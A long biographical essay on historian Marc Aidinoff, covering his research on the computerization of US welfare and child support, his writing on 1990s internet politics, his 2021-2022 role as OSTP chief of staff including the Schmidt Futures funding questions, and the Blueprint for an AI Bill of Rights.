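# Marc Aidinoff: Historian of Technology and White House Science Office Chief of Staff

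## Education, political work and academic posts

Marc Aidinoff is a historian of science and technology at Harvard University who has alternated between scholarship and Democratic politics. He studies how digital technologies and domestic policy have shaped each other in the United States, especially in the welfare system. In 2022 he was chief of staff of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the US president on science and technology and coordinates federal policy in those areas. That October, OSTP issued the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document that sets out five protections for people affected by automated systems.

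People interested in AI policy will most likely look him up because of the Blueprint, but his research is also relevant. His dissertation and forthcoming book are about what happened when American states moved welfare administration onto computers, decades before the current wave of AI. Harvard's Department of the History of Science lists him on its faculty page as a co-author of *Auditing AI* (MIT Press, 2026) and of a National Academy of Sciences volume on AI in scientific research.

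### From the Obama campaign to graduate school

Aidinoff received his bachelor's degree from Harvard College in 2012, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's page *Marc Aidinoff*. He then worked on Barack Obama's presidential campaign, which, judging by the date, must have been the 2012 re-election campaign. *PhD student Marc Aidinoff explores how technology impacts public policy*, a 2019 MIT News profile, says he then spent three years as a policy adviser in the administration, two of them on Vice President Joe Biden's staff. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (2022), in announcing his later appointment there, gave his exact title on Biden's staff as Assistant Director for Domestic and Economic Policy and the dates as 2013 to 2015. Neither account specifies where he spent the third year. The title does not mention technology, which fits his later description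 of coming to computers through an interest in poverty and civil rights.

He also worked in data analytics at Civis Analytics, a company that grew out of Obama's 2012 campaign, and at OpenLabs USA, a progressive research group. OSTP mentioned both jobs in its announcement but didn't give dates or describe what he did, so they may have overlapped with his doctoral work. Harvard says he was also a strategic consultant for political campaigns but doesn't give dates.

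In the MIT profile, Aidinoff begins explaining his move from policy to history with the "digital divide" of the 1990s, the gap between people who had computers and internet access and people who did not. President Bill Clinton, Vice President Al Gore and the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson all described closing that gap as a fundamental civil rights issue. Aidinoff wanted to know what it meant for civil rights to become a matter of access to machines, and for the lack of an internet connection to count as a form of poverty. A government that defines poverty partly as lacking a connection may offer equipment and training where an earlier one would have offered money.

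Aidinoff told MIT News that questions about where a policy's assumptions come from "were getting under my skin" while he worked in policy. Advisers have little time for such questions, so he became, in his words, "a card-carrying historian." MIT's School of Humanities, Arts, and Social Sciences produced the profile, which is friendly and unlikely to include any less flattering reasons for the move. He has continued to work on the subject he named in 2019.

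### Training at MIT

He earned his doctorate in HASTS, MIT's program in History, Anthropology, and Science, Technology, and Society. The last of the three fields studies how scientific knowledge and technical systems shape, and are shaped by, society and politics. A student in the program might study government software much as another historian would study a statute, asking who wrote it, for whom, and what it required people to do.

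Aidinoff credited the HASTS faculty with teaching him to stay dissatisfied until he had worked out how to "construct the archive" that suited his question. "Archives aren't just things that are waiting for you to discover," he said. His own archive included many newspapers and computer manuals.

An example he gave in the same interview shows why he needed them. A person applying for welfare sits across from a caseworker who has a computer on the desk, and the historian wants to know whether it matters who wrote the software. The papers of a president or a congressional committee can show what politicians wanted from a welfare program, but they are much less likely to show what information the caseworker had to enter or what the computer did with it. A manual can help with that, and a local newspaper can help show how people understood the new system when it arrived. Nobody is likely to have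 filed all of this together, so the historian has to decide what would count as an answer and then look for the evidence.

Aidinoff described visiting the George H. W. Bush Presidential Library in College Station, Texas, where he went through policy memos and computer manuals. He wanted to see how information moved around the executive branch and how policymakers would have understood the systems they were discussing. His earlier career presumably helped, since he had written and reviewed the same kinds of documents.

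His chapter "Centrists against the Center," in Abbate and Dick's *Abstractions and Embodiments* (2022), a collection on the history of computing, is a good example of the method. It opens with a 1996 story from the *Patriot Ledger*, a Massachusetts newspaper, about David Higgs, a father of two in suburban Weymouth. Higgs paid $20 a month for internet access and a small personal web page, where he posted the local school committee's memoranda and meeting minutes. He told the paper that this was "the Jeffersonian idea of democracy."

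Aidinoff treats the remark as evidence. Historians of technology often look for politics hidden in devices that seem neutral, but he argues that the decade's politicians and internet advocates, like Higgs, proclaimed the politics of the network. To show what had changed, he contrasts the language of these politicians and advocates with a 1964 technical report that the engineer Paul Baran wrote at the RAND Corporation for the US Air Force. Baran compared centralized, decentralized and distributed communication networks by whether they would keep working after an enemy destroyed some of their stations. By the 1990s, advocates were defending the same broad design principle by invoking Thomas Jefferson and his independent farmers. Aidinoff also points out that Jefferson's liberty depended on mass enslavement and that his farmers depended on a good deal of government support.

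The newspaper story about one father in Weymouth shows that the vocabulary had reached people well outside Washington, but it is not enough to support an argument about the politics of the internet. For his larger claim, that political stories helped shape how people designed and regulated networks, Aidinoff relies on the centrist Democrats around Clinton and Gore and on the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that borrowed the same language to argue for particular kinds of government intervention.

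Aidinoff also went to Mississippi to look for sources. He spent a semester at the University of Mississippi, and over several summers he taught college-preparation courses to high school students in the Mississippi Delta for Freedom Summer Collegiate. The organization continues the work of the 1964 Freedom Summer, when civil rights volunteers went to the state to register Black voters and run schools. Aidinoff said his colleagues at MIT had encouraged him to spend time in places where he was less comfortable, and he named rural Mississippi as one.

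Mississippi seems to have changed the project as well. As of 2019, his dissertation began in 1984, the year the Bell telephone system was broken up, Apple launched the Macintosh, and the federal government started measuring citizens' access to computers. All three were national events, and the first two are familiar from the history of the computer industry. The finished dissertation, *A More Updated Union* (Aidinoff, 2022), begins in 1968, when the state of Mississippi founded an agency to centralize its government computing. By then he was writing about how computerization had remade the welfare state, with the South at the center. He has not said that his time in Mississippi caused the shift, but one would expect it from someone who had learned to build his archive around a question and then found much of the material in one state.

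While at MIT, he also held a position with the Internet Policy Research Initiative, a group within the university's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. He said he constantly spent time with computer scientists and could not do his work without people who challenged it from both engineering and social-science perspectives. He uses computer manuals as historical evidence, and engineers can tell him when he has misunderstood one.

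His adviser was David Kaiser, a historian of science and physicist at MIT. In 2019 the Horowitz Foundation for Social Policy gave Aidinoff its John Stanley Award for History and Ethics, which helped pay for his archive trips. Harvard's page also lists funding for the research from the National Science Foundation, the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress, and the Charles Babbage Institute, a research center and archive for the history of computing at the University of Minnesota.

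Sources differ on the date of Aidinoff's doctorate. The Institute for Advanced Study gives 2021, but MIT's library record shows that he submitted the thesis on January 19, 2022, and dates it to February 2022. OSTP was already calling him "Dr. Aidinoff" on January 20. He may have defended the thesis in 2021 and completed the paperwork and formally received the degree in 2022, which would explain all of these dates, but none of the three institutions has confirmed this. February 2022 is the date to use when citing the thesis.

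### Fellowships and the Harvard appointment

He was already working at OSTP when he submitted it. He had been acting chief of staff there since the fall of 2021, and he served as chief of staff until November 2022, when the office announced his successor (White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, 2022).

His résumé next lists a fellowship from the Jefferson Scholars Foundation, a private foundation at the University of Virginia, but sources differ on its name and date. The Institute for Advanced Study calls him a 2023 Monell National Fellow in Technology and Democracy. The Jefferson Scholars Foundation puts him in its class of 2022, apparently as the Hilliard Family Jefferson Fellow. Its separate list of Monell fellows, *Ambrose Monell Foundation National Fellow in Technology and Democracy*, has one name each for 2019, 2020, 2021 and 2024, and does not include him.

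The type of fellowship is also unclear. According to the Jefferson Scholars Foundation's *2017 Annual Report* (2017), the National Fellowship supports outstanding PhD candidates from universities around the country during their dissertation year, and the fellows present their work at an annual conference. The foundation took over the program in July 2017, 16 years after Brian Balogh, a historian at Virginia, created it. The program would suit an MIT student writing about technology and government, but Aidinoff spent most of 2022 running a White House office and had finished his dissertation by 2023. He may have held the award earlier than either date suggests, or the foundation may have made an exception to its usual terms. Harvard also lists the foundation among his funders, so its support is not in doubt, but the year and exact title of the award remain uncertain.

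After the White House, he became a research associate in the School of Social Science at the Institute for Advanced Study, an independent research center in Princeton, New Jersey. There he worked on a book about the computerization of the US welfare state since 1974. His Harvard page lists it as forthcoming under the title *Rebooting Liberalism: The Computerization of the Social Contract, 1974-2004*. He also joined the institute's Science, Technology, and Social Values Lab. The institute's *Affiliates* page lists the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who led OSTP for much of 2022, as the lab's principal investigator, so he was still working with a colleague from the White House.

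Aidinoff's appointment at Harvard began in the 2025–2026 academic year, and the university lists him among that year's new ladder faculty, its term for tenured and tenure-track professors. *New Faculty Associates*, from Harvard's Weatherhead Center for International Affairs, lists him as joining the center as a faculty associate the same year. An undated biography from Equitable Growth, a Washington research organization that studies inequality, calls him an "incoming" assistant professor, so it must predate his start. It gives his field as the history of technology, but his Harvard title is Assistant Professor of the History of Science. His department lists his research areas as the history of computing, automation and AI, along with social policy, and he teaches a course called "Technoscience and US Politics".

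One of his two other affiliations related to AI is with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. The center's biography of him repeats the history department's text almost word for word, so it confirms the connection but adds nothing to the chronology.

The other is with the Digital Due Process Clinic at Cornell University, which is less well known and closer to his research. Ziewitz (2021), in *Website: Digital Due Process Clinic*, describes a program, founded in September 2019, that applies the law school clinic model to social science. In a law clinic, students learn by working on real clients' cases under supervision. At Cornell, teams of undergraduates from several disciplines work with people who feel that an automated decision system has mistreated them. The students use qualitative research to document what happened to each person, and they look for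 relief that does not require going to court.

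## How computers changed the American welfare state

Aidinoff's main subject is Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), the program most Americans meant when they said "welfare." Congress created it in the Social Security Act of 1935 to help states support needy children without fathers. It later covered a wider group. According to the House Ways and Means Committee's *Green Book*, AFDC paid cash to families in which a parent was absent, incapacitated, dead or unemployed, and usually covered the mother as well as the children. A family that met the rules had a legal right to the money, but each state set its own payment levels, and a county or state employee decided whether the family qualified.

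Social Security pensions and welfare for poor mothers came out of the same 1935 act. The pensions ran on IBM punch cards almost from the start, but in *The Big Blue Welfare State*, a paper for the Business History Conference, Aidinoff points out that welfare for poor mothers stayed decentralized and depended on caseworkers into the 1970s. His dissertation is about what changed when those caseworkers got computers too.

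### Mississippi's welfare computers

Aidinoff's *A More Updated Union* starts with Democrats trying to rebuild their party's strength in the South. Many of them called themselves neoliberals, which in the 1980s meant Democrats who wanted the party to put economic growth ahead of large federal programs. Other Americans mocked the region as backward, and its politicians could campaign on a promise to "never be last again." Computers suited these politicians because they made a state government look modern and gave it new ways to run its programs.

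Mississippi had already founded the Central Data Processing Authority (CDPA) in 1968 to coordinate its departments' use of computers. In *A Performance Evaluation of the Central Data Processing Authority* (1977), the legislature's PEER Committee found that CDPA was planning and buying equipment as lawmakers intended, but had put less effort into looking for work that would benefit from automation. In *A Management and Operational Review of the Central Data Processing Authority* (1989), the committee credited the agency with sparing Mississippi the excess capacity and high costs that some other states had run into.

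Aidinoff claims that institutions like CDPA "enabled and enacted" the new liberal politics. The reviews suggest that in its first decade the agency was mostly a purchasing and planning office, and that legislators valued it for controlling costs. This makes it less likely that anyone set up CDPA with a new kind of welfare in mind, but his claim could still be right, because a purchasing office can end up deciding what other agencies are able to do.

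The Mississippi Application Verification Eligibility Reporting and Information Control System, or MAVERICS, handled welfare applications. It checked what applicants had told the state and helped determine whether they qualified. Aidinoff writes that to seek help by the end of the century was "to wait for a caseworker to find you in the system."

An invented case, based on the general rules of the period, shows how aid could become a debt. A mother of two applies for AFDC and tells the caseworker that she has no earnings and that the children's father has left. The caseworker enters the family's names, Social Security numbers and income. From the mid-1980s, federal law required states to compare these details with wage, benefit and tax records. If an employer has reported wages for her, the caseworker has to resolve the discrepancy. If there is no discrepancy and her income is under the state's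 limit, she gets, say, $120 a month.

Her application also leads to a case against the father. As a condition of aid, she has to help the state find him and sign over her right to child support. Suppose a court orders him to pay $100 a month and he pays nothing for a year. By then the state has given the family $1,440, and he owes $1,200. When the state finds him, it takes the $1,200 out of his wages and keeps it as repayment for the aid, sharing it with the federal government. The family gets none of it. For some years federal rules gave families the first $50 of a payment made on time, but this one was late. Most of the public money spent on two poor children has become a debt that their father owes to the state.

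The requirement that mothers cooperate has outlasted AFDC. The Mississippi Department of Human Services' *Administrative Code Provisions* (2018) list it as a condition of aid under Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), which replaced AFDC in the state in October 1996.

Aidinoff argues that computerization turned political choices about whole classes of people into technical problems. Voters can argue about whether a poor father should reimburse the government for feeding his children. Once an agency has a system for collecting from him, its staff mostly work out how to find him and process the payment. Aidinoff thinks this strengthened racial inequality, presumably because decisions with a long racial history now looked like neutral administration.

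The dissertation ends in 2001, when a Mississippi agency built a huge facility to process incoming payments from citizens. Aidinoff describes a shift from uneven local entitlements to "a national regime of extraction," in which noncustodial parents (those who don't live with their children) took over costs that the state and federal governments had carried. In his account, the welfare state survived the cuts of the late twentieth century but did more collecting and punishing. Parents in Mississippi who fall behind on child support can lose their licenses or go to jail, according to the Clarke County Tribune, a local newspaper.

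The policy of pursuing fathers was older than the computers. In 1950 Congress provided for welfare offices to notify law enforcement when they aided a child whose parent had deserted the family. The Senate Finance Committee tried to strengthen collection in 1967 and then backed the federal child support program that began in 1975. It expected the program to lower costs for taxpayers, but it also argued that all children have a right to support from their fathers and that effective collection would deter men from leaving. So computers may explain how the government became able to pursue fathers on a large scale, but they can't explain why it decided to do so.

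The committee's argument also bears on whether Aidinoff's word "extraction" is accurate. Few people object to making a father with a decent income support his children. Taking money from a father who is poor himself is harder to defend, especially when the state keeps it. "Extraction" therefore describes AFDC cases fairly well, but it fits much less well when the money goes to the child.

### How systems moved between states

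Some of Mississippi's welfare technology came from other states. Aidinoff uses the term "technological federalism" for the movement of technical experts and systems between states. His main example, in *The Big Blue Welfare State*, is an eligibility verification system that went from Alaska to North Dakota and then to Mississippi, where it was presumably the basis of MAVERICS. IBM and private consultants carried such systems from state to state, and caseworkers changed their routines to suit software originally written for a different office. State programs that had developed separately became more alike.

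Federal money gave states a good reason to buy computer systems. In 1980 Congress agreed to pay up to 90 percent of states' costs of developing and running automated child support systems, according to GAO, Congress's auditing agency. A state could therefore get a $10 million system for as little as $1 million of its own money. Because the federal share varied with the kind of spending, a consultant who knew the rules could be very useful to a poor state.

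Federal officials also intervened more directly. For a time they told states to adapt a child support system that another state already had, but they later made this optional. Aidinoff calls consultants and technology companies "the agents of federalism." That seems right as a description of who did the work, but federal funding and rules did much to create the market they worked in.

### From rights to contracts

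*Computerizing a Covenant* (Aidinoff 2024) extends the argument to Washington. The essay is a chapter of *Mastery and Drift*, a collection on professional-class liberals edited by the historians Brent Cebul and Lily Geismer. Aidinoff argues that liberals in the 1980s wanted to make welfare less useful as a racial issue in elections. Ronald Reagan had attacked "welfare queens," and Republicans regularly described AFDC as wasteful. Liberals hoped that if computers made the program accurate and professional, there would be less to attack.

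In Aidinoff's view, the basis of welfare shifted from rights to contracts. Under what he calls rights-based liberalism, a family gets help because it meets the legal conditions, and the payment creates no debt. Under contract-based liberalism, somebody owes something in return for the aid, so the government needs records of who owes what and whether they have paid. Computerized accounting made this practical and made the debts look like objective facts.

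He follows the change from the states to Congress and back. State officials and technicians first linked databases to reduce fraud, which required common technical standards. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan of New York then led a national effort, with support from Arkansas governor Bill Clinton. Their approach became part of the Family Support Act of 1988, which put more federal money into computerization. With better systems, states collected child support more aggressively to offset their welfare spending.

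The 1988 act required every state with an AFDC program to cover needy two-parent families whose main earner was unemployed, starting in October 1990, according to ASPE, the planning office of the federal health department. States that had not covered these families before could limit the aid to six months in any 13-month period. The act also revised AFDC's education and training requirements. Because poor families got wider coverage along with new obligations, the later chapter's language of contract fits the act better than the dissertation's language of extraction.

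Rights and contracts are hard to separate completely. The Senate Finance Committee had justified child support collection as a right of the child, and AFDC had always come with conditions. Aidinoff's claim is about which idea governed the program. He describes the older entitlements as local and uneven, so he isn't claiming that computers took secure rights away from poor families. A reader could accept his claim and still think the change was smaller than he does.

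He concludes that the computerized welfare state was effective at collecting debts in all 50 states but politically weak. Its workings were opaque and it had become national, he argues, which made it vulnerable to a national reform. In 1996 Congress and Clinton replaced AFDC with TANF, which ended the entitlement. His explanation is plausible, but it's hard to know how much computerization contributed. Republicans had won Congress in 1994 and Clinton had campaigned on ending welfare as people knew it, so AFDC might well have been replaced even if every caseworker had still been using paper.

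In 1997 GAO reported that the federal government had spent more than $2 billion on child support systems, but many were unfinished and states were collecting money in only about 20 percent of cases. The 1996 welfare law required a database that worked across state lines, and by 2003 officials were describing a real change. *Child support gets a support system* (Route Fifty, 2003) quotes Michele Monahan, who worked on child support enforcement in Massachusetts, as saying that there used to be "very little you could do" once a parent left the state. Finding such a parent had taken months or years of investigation.

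Mississippi's payment office still had problems in 2010. When a contractor visited that year, the Clarke County Tribune reported, one worker was responsible for all the payments that nobody could immediately match to a case. Mothers were complaining of long delays. Computers seem to have made it much easier to find parents and take their money, but they did not guarantee that it reached the right family.

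In *Thinking like a Technocrat* (Cleveland Review of Books, 2025), Henry Tonks, a doctoral candidate in history at Boston University, finds Aidinoff's chapter insightful on how liberals' enthusiasm for technology was connected to their professional identity and their approach to government. He notes that Tommy Thompson, the Republican governor of Wisconsin, pioneered welfare computerization, so it can't have depended on liberal ideas alone. But Tonks argues that it became a special cause for Democrats such as Clinton, Michael Dukakis of Massachusetts and Ray Mabus of Mississippi, who saw it as a way to take welfare out of politics. He thinks this habit of presenting policy as sensible management has hurt Democrats in elections.

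### From the dissertation to the book

Aidinoff had moved his starting date from 1984 to 1968 by the time he finished his dissertation. His book, *Rebooting Liberalism*, is supposed to cover 1974 to 2004. He has not explained the new dates, but Congress passed the law creating the federal child support program at the end of 1974, which would be a sensible place to begin a national history of how aid became debt. The reason for ending in 2004 is less obvious.

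As of June 2026, Harvard's Department of the History of Science listed no publisher or publication date for the book. According to its description, the book will have "a sharp focus on the Southern political context," so Mississippi will probably remain important. For now, the dissertation is the fullest version of the argument.

### The Jeffersonian internet

Clinton, along with Gore, is also a central figure in "Centrists against the Center," Aidinoff's chapter in Abbate and Dick. By the late 1980s Democrats had lost five of the previous six presidential elections. The party's centrists worried that white voters associated it too closely with Black civil rights, that it cared more about equality than economic growth, and that it looked old. Thomas Jefferson was a convenient symbol for them because he was a Southerner and a founder of the party, he stood for decentralized power, and Clinton's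 middle name was Jefferson.

Gore wanted the federal government to help build a national computer network. He feared that private companies would produce a collection of incompatible systems, or would not invest at all until someone showed the network was useful. He proposed "federal seed capital" to draw in private money. In a 1991 article for *Scientific American*, he compared unused information to grain rotting in silos, and American capitalism to a parallel computer, which spreads its work over many small processors. A decentralized network could then seem naturally American even though the government was helping to pay for it.

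Mitchell Kapor, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wanted a smaller federal role, in which the network would be private and the government would fund research, promote technical standards, and protect privacy and free speech. In 1993 he wrote that life online might be turning out "exactly as Thomas Jefferson would have wanted." The government handed the internet's main network to private operators in 1995. Aidinoff sees this as a compromise with the state and argues that Jeffersonian language helped by making the arrangement sound familiar and unthreatening to the Democrats in power.

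He shows convincingly that people used this language on purpose to sell policies. It is harder to show that the language affected the network itself. The basic technical design already existed, and the main questions left in the 1990s were who would own the network and pay for it. "Jeffersonian" could also suit almost any answer. The *Guardian* applied it to Tony Blair's plans for cheap universal access in Britain, while the Republican Newt Gingrich was using Jefferson to promote a more libertarian internet. Even David Higgs, the father in Weymouth, was mostly posting material from two school committee members who wanted a more patriotic curriculum.

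Scholars have said little about the chapter. Penn (2024) reviewed the whole collection in *Computing as sugar* for the *British Journal for the History of Science* and mentioned Aidinoff only in a list of chapters he thought strong enough to stand alone.

### Sorting the deserving from the undeserving

In March 2021, Congress was about to pass President Biden's American Rescue Plan, which included $1,400 checks for most people earning less than $75,000. Aidinoff, still a doctoral student, drew on his research to defend giving help broadly in a *Washington Post* essay, *The History of Using Computers to Distribute Benefits Like Biden's Relief Checks* (2021). The history site Bunk republished the essay.

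Aidinoff argues that bad policy causes government technology to fail as often as bad engineering does. Since the 1930s, officials have believed that they could use machines to determine who deserved help. By 1980 federal agencies were making decisions about what the historian Dan Bouk calls a "data double," the version of a person that exists in government databases. But people move, have children, get sick and take on extra work, so the data double is often wrong. A policy that requires a precise judgment about each person will produce errors that programmers can't fix.

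Aidinoff's main example is HealthCare.gov, the website where people bought insurance under the Affordable Care Act. It crashed when it opened in 2013. To offer someone a plan, the site had to combine information from several sources, confirm the person's legal status, calculate a subsidy and find suitable insurers. Aidinoff suggests that the law required technology "to do the wrong thing."

The example is weaker than it looks, because engineers repaired the site without any change to the law, and people went on to get individual subsidies through it. The policy made the engineering harder and failure more likely, but it didn't make success impossible. Social Security is another difficult case for Aidinoff. It has kept individual earnings records since the 1930s, and he quotes Labor Secretary Frances Perkins's delight at the IBM machines that made this possible. However, Social Security does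 not have to judge whether a retired person is poor enough to deserve a pension, and he objects mainly to that kind of judgment.

Senator Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, was concerned that the relief checks were not targeted enough. Aidinoff responds by asking who the "wrong" families are supposed to be, as if the concern were mainly moral. There is also a simple budget argument for targeting. A government with $140,000 for a town of 100 people, 25 of whom are in serious trouble, can give everyone $1,400 or give those 25 people $5,600 each. If the government can identify them reliably, the second policy does far more for the people who most need help.

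But suppose the application process misses ten of the 25. Those ten get nothing, when a universal payment would have given them $1,400 each. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen warned of such "pockets of pain" that highly targeted aid would miss. Targeting also takes time and staff, which matters a lot in an emergency. The choice depends on how many people the government would wrongly exclude and how much that would hurt them, compared with how much more it could give everyone else who qualifies. Aidinoff's history is good evidence that officials tend to underestimate the errors. He doesn't estimate how large they would have been in 2021, so we can't tell from the essay whether Collins was wrong about these checks.

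The government also had to sort people to send the checks. It set an income limit and relied heavily on tax records to decide whom to pay, which made it harder to reach people who didn't file returns. The checks were still simpler than HealthCare.gov because most people did not have to apply and the government could use information it already had. Aidinoff wanted the bill's modernization money to go toward systems like this, which he would judge by how widely and quickly they delivered help.

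## Chief of staff at the White House science office, 2021 to 2022

Aidinoff was working at OSTP within about six months of writing about the relief checks. The office, which Congress created in 1976, deals with subjects as different as cancer, nuclear risks and radio spectrum, but has very little power of its own.

In *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, a Congressional Research Service report, Blevins (2023) describes the office's role in the research budget. OSTP and the Office of Management and Budget, which assembles the president's budget, write a joint memo on research priorities. Agencies use the memo and OSTP's advice as they draft their own budgets. OSTP then helps the budget office check the drafts against the president's plans. The president, the budget director and the Cabinet make the final decisions. OSTP can't make an agency pay for anything, and it doesn't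 regulate companies, so most of what it achieves depends on persuading people elsewhere in the government.

### Three directors in a year

Aidinoff became a senior adviser and acting chief of staff at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in the fall of 2021, when the geneticist Eric Lander was director. On January 20, 2022, the office announced that Aidinoff would be chief of staff. His job was to coordinate the work of Lander and six divisions: climate and environment, energy, health and life sciences, science and society, technology, and policy. The announcement highlighted three projects: pandemic preparedness, cancer, and "algorithmic accountability," meaning ways to hold people responsible for what their automated systems do. A deputy, Kevin Lo, helped him with day-to-day management.

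Lander resigned less than three weeks later. On February 7, Politico reported that a White House investigation had found credible evidence that he bullied his staff. Rachel Wallace, OSTP's former general counsel, had prompted the investigation. She first complained about Lander in early 2021, months before Aidinoff arrived.

President Biden then divided Lander's job, a controversial decision, according to Physics World's *Eric Lander resignation leads to controversial split of US presidential science adviser* (2022). Alondra Nelson, Lander's deputy for science and society, took over OSTP. Francis Collins, a former director of the National Institutes of Health, became the president's temporary science adviser.

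Aidinoff stayed on as Nelson's chief of staff. For more than seven months, nobody at OSTP had Senate confirmation, because Biden had not nominated anyone for the four associate director posts that Congress allows. Blevins and Roan (2023) point out in *The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* that Senate-confirmed officials sometimes have more influence when agencies negotiate. Nelson and Aidinoff were therefore probably at some disadvantage in an office that already had to rely on persuasion.

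The Senate confirmed Arati Prabhakar as director on September 22, 2022. She was just taking over when OSTP published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights on October 4, and by mid-October the leaders of the House Science Committee were writing to her as director. On November 15, OSTP announced that Asad Ramzanali, its director of legislative affairs, would succeed Aidinoff. OSTP didn't give Aidinoff's last day, so he may have stayed a little longer in another role.

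### The Schmidt Futures money

Aidinoff was also part of a dispute about who paid OSTP's staff. The office has long depended on other organizations for many of its people. Blevins and Roan put its own payroll for fiscal year 2022 at 26 full-time-equivalent employees, but a staff list from that October has 136 names. Many of the others were presumably on loan from federal agencies, universities and nonprofits, often with somebody else paying their salaries. OSTP didn't publish a breakdown under Biden. Under Clinton and Obama, such temporary staff made up about two-thirds of the office.

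The Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a law from the early 1970s, lets federal agencies temporarily borrow staff from universities and eligible nonprofits, which can keep paying their salaries. Companies can't take part. Schmidt Futures, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, is legally a limited liability company, so it apparently couldn't sponsor anyone directly, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*. But it could give money to the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit whose Day One Project placed fellows in the government, and the federation could pay the fellows.

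On March 28, 2022, Politico's Alex Thompson reported in "A Google Billionaire's Fingerprints Are All Over Biden's Science Office" that Schmidt Futures had indirectly paid two OSTP employees. One was Aidinoff, who was paid this way for six weeks.

The fullest account of these events outside Politico is a letter that Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, sent to Prabhakar the following January. Drawing on Politico's reporting, Grassley (2023) cites an August 2021 email in which Elaine Ho, then OSTP's deputy chief of staff for workforce, wrote that the Department of Energy had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source for Marc," who would join OSTP as a Day One fellow. After six weeks, Aidinoff became acting chief of staff and the fellowship ended. Grassley said it was unclear why the Department of Energy had been involved.

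Blevins writes that Schmidt's money indirectly paid "the chief of staff for a six week period," but in Grassley's account, those six weeks came before Aidinoff took that job. Federal guidance would have made it hard to combine the job with this kind of assignment anyway. Someone on such an assignment can lead a project but can't discipline employees or write their annual reviews, and a chief of staff would normally expect to do both.

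Schmidt had investments in several AI companies, and OSTP worked on AI policy. Protect the Public's Trust (2022), a watchdog group that sued OSTP for records, quotes Politico as reporting that his ties to the office raised "significant" ethical concerns for Wallace and that her legal team regularly flagged potential conflicts of interest. An official may go easy on a donor without being asked, and a donor who supports several people in a small office may find it easier to get his calls returned.

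Wallace had filed a formal whistleblower complaint earlier that month. She alleged that Lander had let staff take outside money after she warned him that doing so broke ethics rules, according to a Washington Post report carried by The Independent as *Whistleblower alleges bullying, ethical lapses at White House science office*. A White House official responded that Congress had given agencies "multiple pathways" to bring in staff from outside the government, and that ethics counsel had approved the arrangements. The official was defending the practice in general and did not say what OSTP's lawyers thought of Aidinoff's fellowship.

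Schmidt Futures replied to Politico the day the article came out. In its *Statement on Science Funding* (2022), it said that it was one of 20 contributors to the federation's fund, that a neutral party administered the money, and that it had no control over appointments or policy. It also cited the law that created OSTP, which requires the director to make the fullest possible use of outside personnel, with their consent.

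Ho's email only partly supports this reply. She linked Schmidt Futures by name to one particular person, so at least some officials didn't see the money as coming from an anonymous pool. According to an article in *Issues in Science and Technology* cited by the Tech Transparency Project, Schmidt Futures had also led the effort to set up the Day One Project, which would make it much more than one donor among 20. But the email also suggests that officials had already chosen Aidinoff and were looking for somebody to pay him, which would be unsurprising, since he had worked for Biden before.

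Aidinoff also had an earlier, looser connection to Schmidt. He once worked at Civis Analytics, and Winters (2022) lists Schmidt as a founder and board member of the firm in *Playing Both Sides*, an analysis for the privacy group EPIC. Winters doesn't mention Aidinoff's job there or suggest that it was related to the fellowship.

The claim about Aidinoff is that Schmidt Futures indirectly paid him for six weeks. Grassley, Winters and Protect the Public's Trust don't accuse him of breaking a rule, hiding the payments or doing anything for Schmidt in return. Protect the Public's Trust listed him among the people whose communications it wanted to see, but the list also covered Wallace and every political appointee in the office. The group said it wanted to find out whether OSTP officials were meeting their ethical obligations.

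Grassley asked OSTP for the agreements behind all its appointments of this kind and had not received them by February 6, 2023, according to Blevins. The agreements could show what Aidinoff was supposed to do during the six weeks and how anyone had checked for conflicts of interest. Without them, it is reasonable to object to how OSTP paid its staff, but there is no evidence that Aidinoff did anything wrong.

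### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

Winters worried that Schmidt's influence would push federal AI policy toward developing the technology and away from protecting people. But the best-known AI document that OSTP published while Aidinoff was chief of staff, at 73 pages, is almost entirely about protection. Meanwhile, a private group that Schmidt had started was dismissing protective regulation as "FOMO," or fear of missing out. This is evidence against the idea that Schmidt's money bought him the policy he wanted, but it is weak evidence because the document had no legal force and so placed little burden on technology companies.

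The Blueprint sets out five protections. Sorelle Friedler, an OSTP official who led its work on AI and society, went through them at an event in December 2022, recorded in the Brookings Institution's *Unpacking the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). They are easier to understand with an example. Suppose a state buys software that flags some applications for benefits as possible fraud. The protections would work roughly like this:

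- **Safe and effective systems.** The state tests the software and doesn't use it if it can't tell fraud from honest mistakes.
- **Algorithmic discrimination protections.** The state checks whether the software wrongly flags Black applicants more often than white ones, and tries to correct any difference.
- **Data privacy.** The software doesn't collect information it has no need for, and applicants have some say in how the state uses what it does collect.
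- **Notice and explanation.** The state tells an applicant that software flagged her case, and why.
- **Human alternatives, consideration and fallback.** She can opt out of the automated process where that is appropriate, and can reach a person who is able to fix a mistake quickly.

For each protection, the document also gives examples of past harm, practical steps for designers and policymakers, and cases where someone is already taking such steps. The protections apply to any automated system, whether or not it uses AI, that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to important services. Even an old welfare system like Mississippi's MAVERICS would count. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who helped write the Blueprint, said in an interview a week after its release that the team wanted a definition that would still apply as technology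 and what people call AI changed (Hendrix, 2022, *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*).

That is very much how Aidinoff thinks about government computers, but Venkatasubramanian's account explains this without assuming Aidinoff's influence, and the work started before Aidinoff arrived. Venkatasubramanian joined OSTP in May 2021, when people there were already thinking about the project, and worked on it with a team until August 2022. Nelson set out the plan in an op-ed in October 2021. The team talked to companies and a group of high school activists, held public events on subjects such as health and criminal justice, and asked for comments on biometrics, technologies that identify or assess people from their bodies or behavior. It also consulted agencies across the government and took time to make sure they were comfortable with the text.

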